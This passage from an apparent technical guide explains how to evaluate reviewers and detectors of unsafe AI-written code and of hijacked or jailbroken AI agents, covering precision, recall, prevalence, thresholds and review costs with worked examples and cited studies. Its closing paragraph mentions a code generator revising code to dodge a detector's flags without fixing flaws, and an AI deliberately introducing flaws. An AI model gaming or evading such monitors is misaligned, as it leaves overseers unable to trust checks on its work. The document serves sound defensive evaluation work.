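The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that Codex's reviewer is less precise on Codex's own code, or that people are less willing to revise a change they delegated to an agent. Zhong and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. AI reviews led to lasting code changes in 30.9% of conversations about AI-written code and 24.5% of those about human-written code. But only 928 of their conversations were AI reviews of AI-written code, compared with more than 154,000 for human-written code.

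Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall on known bugs from OpenAI's codebase while varying how much reasoning the reviewer could do. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code when they reduced its reasoning. An earlier AI reviewer had found these bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed, and recall on all bugs could be much lower.

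A reviewer that is the same underlying model as the code generator may share its blind spots. This arrangement is common. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), Codex reviewed 54% of the Codex-written pull requests that had an AI review, and GitHub's Copilot reviewed 96% of the equivalent Copilot-written ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging code helps only if the reviewer detects at least weak signs of the flaw. If it detects none, a different model or a test that runs the code is more likely to help.

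Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code, but their results suggest it is somewhat less effective. They don't report how many comments or bugs the comparisons include, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

### CriticGPT's adjustable trade-off

OpenAI had already built a reviewer with an adjustable trade-off in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and then ranked several critiques of it. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings. CriticGPT was trained to score well with the reward model, and a search then chose among 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code by the highest value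 of:

reward-model score + k × number of problems highlighted

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more trivial complaints and invented problems. Changing k therefore works much like moving a threshold and requires no retraining.

CriticGPT's purpose was to help people judge ChatGPT's answers, so that their judgements could be used to train better models. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of k was best for this. Finding out would have required collecting new training data and training a model at each setting, which was too expensive.

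Contractors improved on the trade-off by editing CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques of similar thoroughness, whatever the value of k. The contractors often deleted comments, so they were probably filtering out mistakes that CriticGPT could not recognise. But contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique when they worked without help, and few teams could spend that long on every AI-written change.

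### Repository access and running the code

CriticGPT received only short pieces of code, and many later reviewers received only the lines a developer had changed. Suppose a change inserts a customer number into a database query. This is dangerous if the number comes straight from a web form, but harmless if code in another file has already checked that it contains only digits. The changed lines are the same in both cases, so a reviewer that receives nothing else must give them the same score, and any threshold will flag both or neither. A reviewer that can also read the other file can score the dangerous change higher and the harmless one lower, which improves both precision and recall.

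Running the code provides further evidence. Suppose a reviewer suspects 100 flaws, of which 20 are real, and writes a test to trigger each suspected flaw. The tests succeed for 14 of the real flaws and appear to succeed for 2 of the 80 false alarms.

| Result of the test | Real flaws | False alarms | Chance that the flaw is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw triggered | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Flaw not triggered | 6 | 78 | 7% |

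If the break-even is 40%, the reviewer should report none of the suspicions before testing, because each has a 20% chance of being real. After testing, it should report 16, which would catch 14 flaws. If the break-even is 10%, it should report all 100 before testing and only 16 afterwards. In that case, testing raises precision from 20% to 88% but lowers recall on these flaws from 100% to 70%.

Trębacz and colleagues had people rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from running code, because GPT-5 got repository access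 at the same time. Trębacz also said in the talk that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain, so the ratings contain errors.

Reading a repository and running tests takes longer than reading a few changed lines, and the reviewer often lacks the full environment the software runs in. A failed test may therefore mean only that the reviewer could not recreate the right conditions. In the example, a suspicion still has a 7% chance of being real after its test fails. That is too low to report if the loss avoided is 100, but if the loss avoided is 1,000, the break-even probability is only 1% and the reviewer should report the suspicion.

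## How to test a detector of unsafe AI-written code

Nobody knows how common flaws are in ordinary AI-written code, and detectors behave differently on different code, so a team has to test a detector on code like its own. Published evaluations are a poor substitute. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that a real system would not have.

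This example uses an invented detector, Detector X, with invented results. Detector X reads pull requests written by AI agents and scores how likely each one is to contain an exploitable flaw. A company receives 1,000 of these pull requests a week and wants to know whether its security engineers should review the ones that Detector X flags.

### Choosing the unit

The test should count whatever unit the team makes decisions about. The engineers review or skip a whole pull request, so that unit should be the pull request. Counting functions would make sense if developers acted on each function separately, as would counting programs if the team generated small, complete ones.

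A detector's error rate depends on the unit of code it is measured on, such as a function or a pull request. Suppose a detector flags 1% of secure functions. If its false alarms are independent, a secure pull request that changes ten functions has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm.

When a detector is scored on large units, such as pull requests, a flag on a harmless line can also count as correct because the unit has a flaw elsewhere. An engineer who sees that the line is harmless may dismiss the warning and approve the change. The team should therefore count a flaw as found only if the flag points to it.

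### Getting independent labels

The labels must come from an oracle that is independent of the detector. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) did not meet this condition for COBALT, their company's tool. They used COBALT to search AI-written programs for flaws, and for some suspected flaws it used a mathematical solver to prove that a harmful input exists. They then ran other analyzers on 90 programs with proven flaws and reported that these tools missed 88 of them. COBALT could not miss any because it had supplied the list. The proofs are strong evidence that the other tools miss real flaws, but the comparison cannot show how many flaws COBALT misses.

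In the example, the engineers take a random sample of 632 recent pull requests. They write security tests and attack the running software, and two of them judge each suspected flaw without seeing Detector X's score. They find 32 insecure pull requests and label the other 600 secure. They have to examine the unflagged pull requests too, because checking only the flagged ones would measure precision but not recall.

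Since 32 insecure samples are too few to measure recall well, the engineers add 268 older AI-written pull requests with confirmed flaws from the company's records. This makes the test practical but may overstate the detector's recall, because the records contain only flaws that somebody noticed. Detector X finds 244 of the 268 recorded flaws (91%) and 26 of the 32 from the random sample (81%). The gap could be due to chance, but the team should report both figures and the combined recall of 90%.

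Some cases will remain unclear because experts often disagree about which code is insecure. Arp and colleagues warn against removing these cases from the test data, since they will also occur when the detector is in use. The team can calculate the results twice, counting the unclear cases first as secure and then as insecure.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

The team chooses Detector X's threshold on a separate set of older pull requests, aiming to flag about 10% of the secure ones, and then keeps it fixed. If the team tried many thresholds on the test set and reported the best result, part of the apparent success would be luck.

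The two sets should not share near-identical code. AI agents often reuse the same template, so the team should keep all pull requests from the same task in one set. It should also put the more recent code in the test set, since the detector will have to work on future code.

### How many samples are enough

On the test set, Detector X flags 270 of the 300 insecure pull requests and 60 of the 600 secure ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%. For a measured rate r and n samples, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is:

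margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

This gives a recall of 90% ± 3.4 points and a false-positive rate of 10% ± 2.4 points. With only 50 insecure samples, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test could not distinguish a detector that misses one flaw in ten from one that misses three in ten.

Blain and Noiseux made an even smaller comparison, asking each of five language models to review 17 to 19 of its own programs, all with proven flaws. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its programs as vulnerable, and GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18. A chi-squared test across the five models gives a p-value of about 0.11, so chance could explain the differences. The reviews also included no secure programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

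Showing that a detector has a very low false-positive rate requires a large sample of secure code. For the 0.5% limit used in VD-S, a team needs about 600 secure samples with no false alarms to show at 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. If the true rate were exactly 0.5%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n secure samples would be 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 598. If one false alarm occurs, the team needs about 950 secure samples in total.

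A good detector can easily fail such a test. If its actual false-positive rate is 0.25%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 600 secure samples. A team that expects a rate close to the limit should plan for several thousand samples.

These calculations assume independent samples, but pull requests from the same project tend to resemble each other. If the 600 secure pull requests come in groups of ten from 60 projects, and the correlation between outcomes within a project is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The sample then provides about as much information as 316 independent pull requests, and the margin for the false-positive rate grows from 2.4 to 3.3 points. In their study of hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues accounted for this in some of their intervals by resampling whole groups of related tasks instead of single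 sessions.

### Precision at several prevalences

Detector X would have a precision of 90% on a balanced benchmark, but the company cannot expect that in use. The table shows its precision at other prevalences, calculated with the precision formula. The low end of the range uses the unfavourable ends of both margins of error and the high end uses the favourable ends, so the range is somewhat wider than a 95% interval.

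| Prevalence | Precision | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 87–92% |
| 20% | 69% | 64–75% |
| 5% | 32% | 27–39% |
| 1% | 8% | 7–11% |

In this example, prevalence matters far more than the errors in recall and the false-positive rate. The random sample suggests that about 5% of the company's AI-written pull requests are insecure, with a range of roughly 3.5% to 7%. This estimate has to come from the random sample because the engineers deliberately added insecure pull requests to the rest of the test set.

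A team without such a sample has little evidence to rely on. For *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from commits that credited an AI tool, and labelled 7.2% of them vulnerable. That figure is plausible, but a function counted as vulnerable if at least two of three scanners flagged it: Semgrep and two simpler pattern-based tools. Another 12.5% were flagged by one scanner and labelled "uncertain", so at least one scanner flagged nearly 20% of the functions. One project also supplied 29% of the functions.

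### Comparing costs

Precision alone does not show whether the company should use Detector X. The alternatives are to review every AI-written pull request or none of them. Suppose that a review takes one hour and always finds the flaw if there is one, and that a flaw that gets through costs 40 hours more than one that a review catches. With 1,000 pull requests a week, the expected weekly costs in hours are:

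| Prevalence | Review nothing | Review what Detector X flags | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 400 | 148 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 340 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 1,060 | 1,000 |

At 5% prevalence, Detector X flags 45 insecure and 95 secure pull requests, which take 140 hours to review. It misses five flaws, which add another 200 hours. Two-thirds of its flags are false alarms, but it still takes by far the fewest hours of any option.

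With these costs, Detector X is worth using if prevalence is between about 0.3% and 19%. Below that range, too few of the flagged pull requests contain flaws to justify the reviews. Above it, so many of the *unflagged* pull requests contain flaws that the engineers should review those as well. The detector is therefore not worth using at this threshold when prevalence is 20%, even though its precision is higher than at 5%.

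A lower threshold might help. Suppose it gives a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 40%. At 20% prevalence, the weekly total falls from 1,060 to 676 hours, which is less than reviewing everything would take. At 5%, it rises from 340 to 469 hours. The team should repeat the comparison for several thresholds, choose one using the tuning data, and confirm the result on fresh data.

The assumption that reviewers find every flaw is too generous. If they miss 30% of the flaws in the code they review, the total at 5% prevalence becomes 880 hours with Detector X, 1,600 for reviewing everything and 2,000 for reviewing nothing. Using Detector X still takes fewer hours than reviewing everything, but it now saves fewer hours compared with reviewing nothing.

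The team should also compare Detector X with a simple baseline, such as a rule that flags any change to login or database code. Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities, with a basic linear classifier. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the network's recall was 81.8% and the linear classifier's was 96.3%, although their ROC AUCs were almost identical (0.984 and 0.986). The network seemed to rely on accidental features of the dataset, such as buffer sizes. Of the 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in secure code.

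### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

The calculations so far evaluate one threshold at a time. A team comparing several detectors may want a single number that covers all thresholds and reflects how rare flaws are. The area under the precision-recall curve covers all thresholds, but it reflects the prevalence of flaws in the test set, which in the example is an artificial 33%.

Siblini et al. solve this problem by reweighting the false positives. Let π be the prevalence in the test set and π₀ the prevalence of interest. Moving from π to π₀ multiplies the number of secure samples per insecure sample by:

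w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the number of false positives per true positive grows by the same factor, w. Precision at the new prevalence is therefore TP/(TP + w × FP), which is equivalent to the precision formula in the first section. Siblini et al. call this "calibrated" precision, but it does not measure whether a detector's probabilities are accurate.

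To get the average precision, the tester lowers the threshold step by step and weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

average precision at π₀ = Σ (recall at step k − recall at step k − 1) × precision at step k

Suppose Detector X has only three possible thresholds, with recalls of 50%, 90% and 100% and false-positive rates of 1%, 10% and 60%. At 5% prevalence, the precisions are 72%, 32% and 8%, so the average precision is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.50. The average precision would be 0.91 at 50% prevalence and 0.20 at 1%.

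Reweighting is also more precise than discarding insecure samples until the test set has the right prevalence. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded samples in an earlier version of their study, the interval for one detector was about 2.5 times as wide as with reweighting.

The result still depends on choosing a sensible π₀. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, Siblini et al. found that setting π₀ to 50% produced model rankings closer to those from ROC AUC than to those from the original average precision. They recommend a realistic value, which for a team preparing for the worst case could be the lowest prevalence it expects.

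Abbasi and colleagues used the measure to compare detectors of hijacked AI agents. The table shows some of their results on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. AlignmentCheck is a published method that uses a language model, here Llama 3.3, to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The other three detectors were trained on the benchmark.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Average precision at 1% attacks | At 2% | At 10% |
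|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool use and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 |
| Neural network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 |
| Word counts from the full text | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.102 |

Logistic regression and AlignmentCheck have similar ROC AUCs, but at a 2% attack rate, logistic regression has more than twice the average precision because it ranks more real attacks near the top of the list.

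The word-count detector scored almost perfectly on AgentDrift because the benchmark used different templates for attacked and harmless sessions, so the wording differed between them. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the same detector had a ROC AUC of 0.520, and all the detectors trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Reweighting results to correct for prevalence can't fix a test set that is too easy. AlignmentCheck, which had trained on neither benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its standard decision rule would still have a precision of only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate.

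### When the threshold does not carry over

A threshold that flags 10% of secure code in a test may flag far more or far less in use. The clearest measurements of this change come from detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model break its safety rules. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 prompts from a curated collection to set thresholds that would flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of one set, depending on which language model it monitored. On a second set, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5%.

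The small number of prompts was not the main cause of the high false-positive rate, because the rate was lower when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts. But correcting the threshold also reduced detection. For a simple classifier monitoring Llama 2, the average detection rate across 12 types of attack fell from 95% to 71%. The original threshold had caught more attacks partly because it flagged too many harmless prompts.

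A small change in threshold can also change recall greatly. For one type of attack, MTK's recall rose from 11% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. This jump isn't apparent from its ROC AUC of 0.942 for that attack. A team should report recall at several false-positive rates around its target, and separately for each type of flaw if it has enough samples.

A threshold can also be too high. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, chose a threshold for a vulnerability detector on validation data and applied it to later C and C++ code, in which 3.4% of functions were vulnerable. The detector found none of the vulnerable functions in any of five training runs. Its ROC AUC was still 0.782, so a lower threshold would have found some of them. The drop in recall was smaller than it sounds, because similar detectors had found only about 5% of vulnerable functions on the study's main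 test.

A new threshold can't help if the detector ranks functions no better than chance. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes detectors trained on code from FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. The paper recommends choosing thresholds on data from the new project, but the top 10% of the ranking contained only about 10% of QEMU's vulnerable functions, as a random ranking would. F1 was still around 0.4 because vulnerable functions are common in the QEMU data.

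Before relying on Detector X, the company can run it for a few weeks without showing anyone its flags. At 5% prevalence, it should flag 14% of pull requests (4.5% that are unsafe and 9.5% that are safe). If it flags 30%, either prevalence has risen to about 25% or the error rates have changed. The engineers would need to label a new random sample to find out which.

Raising the threshold until the alert rate looks normal is risky because it can lower recall. When Abbasi and colleagues used unlabelled sessions to restore the previous alert rate in unfamiliar settings, their neural network's recall on tool calls fell to between 12% and 27%.

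### When recall and the false-positive rate change

The precision formula assumes fixed error rates, but a new code-generating model, programming language or kind of flaw can change them. For example, the analyzers Lunghi and colleagues tested found about 5% of insecure programs on one Python benchmark and at least 80% on another, a difference that adjusting for prevalence could not have predicted.

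Abbasi and colleagues measured how such a change can develop gradually by hiding tool names from their detectors, as if the agents had started using unfamiliar tools. The logistic regression flagged 19% of harmless sessions when all the tools were known and 66% when none were. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.787, below the 0.830 of a simpler detector that ignored tool names. The simpler detector scored worse in the original test but was the better choice once about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools.

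Measuring how much new code differs from the old may not show how much worse a detector will perform on it. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) reports that vulnerability detectors' performance fell far more on a new project than the measured distance between the datasets suggested. The company should therefore label a new random sample whenever it changes its code generator or starts using a new language. Even a model upgrade could matter, since OpenAI's reviewer had lower recall on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

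The company should also repeat the test if the code generator starts revising its code to avoid Detector X's flags, because these revisions can eliminate flags without fixing the flaws. Recall measured on accidental flaws may not hold for flaws that a person or an AI system introduced deliberately.
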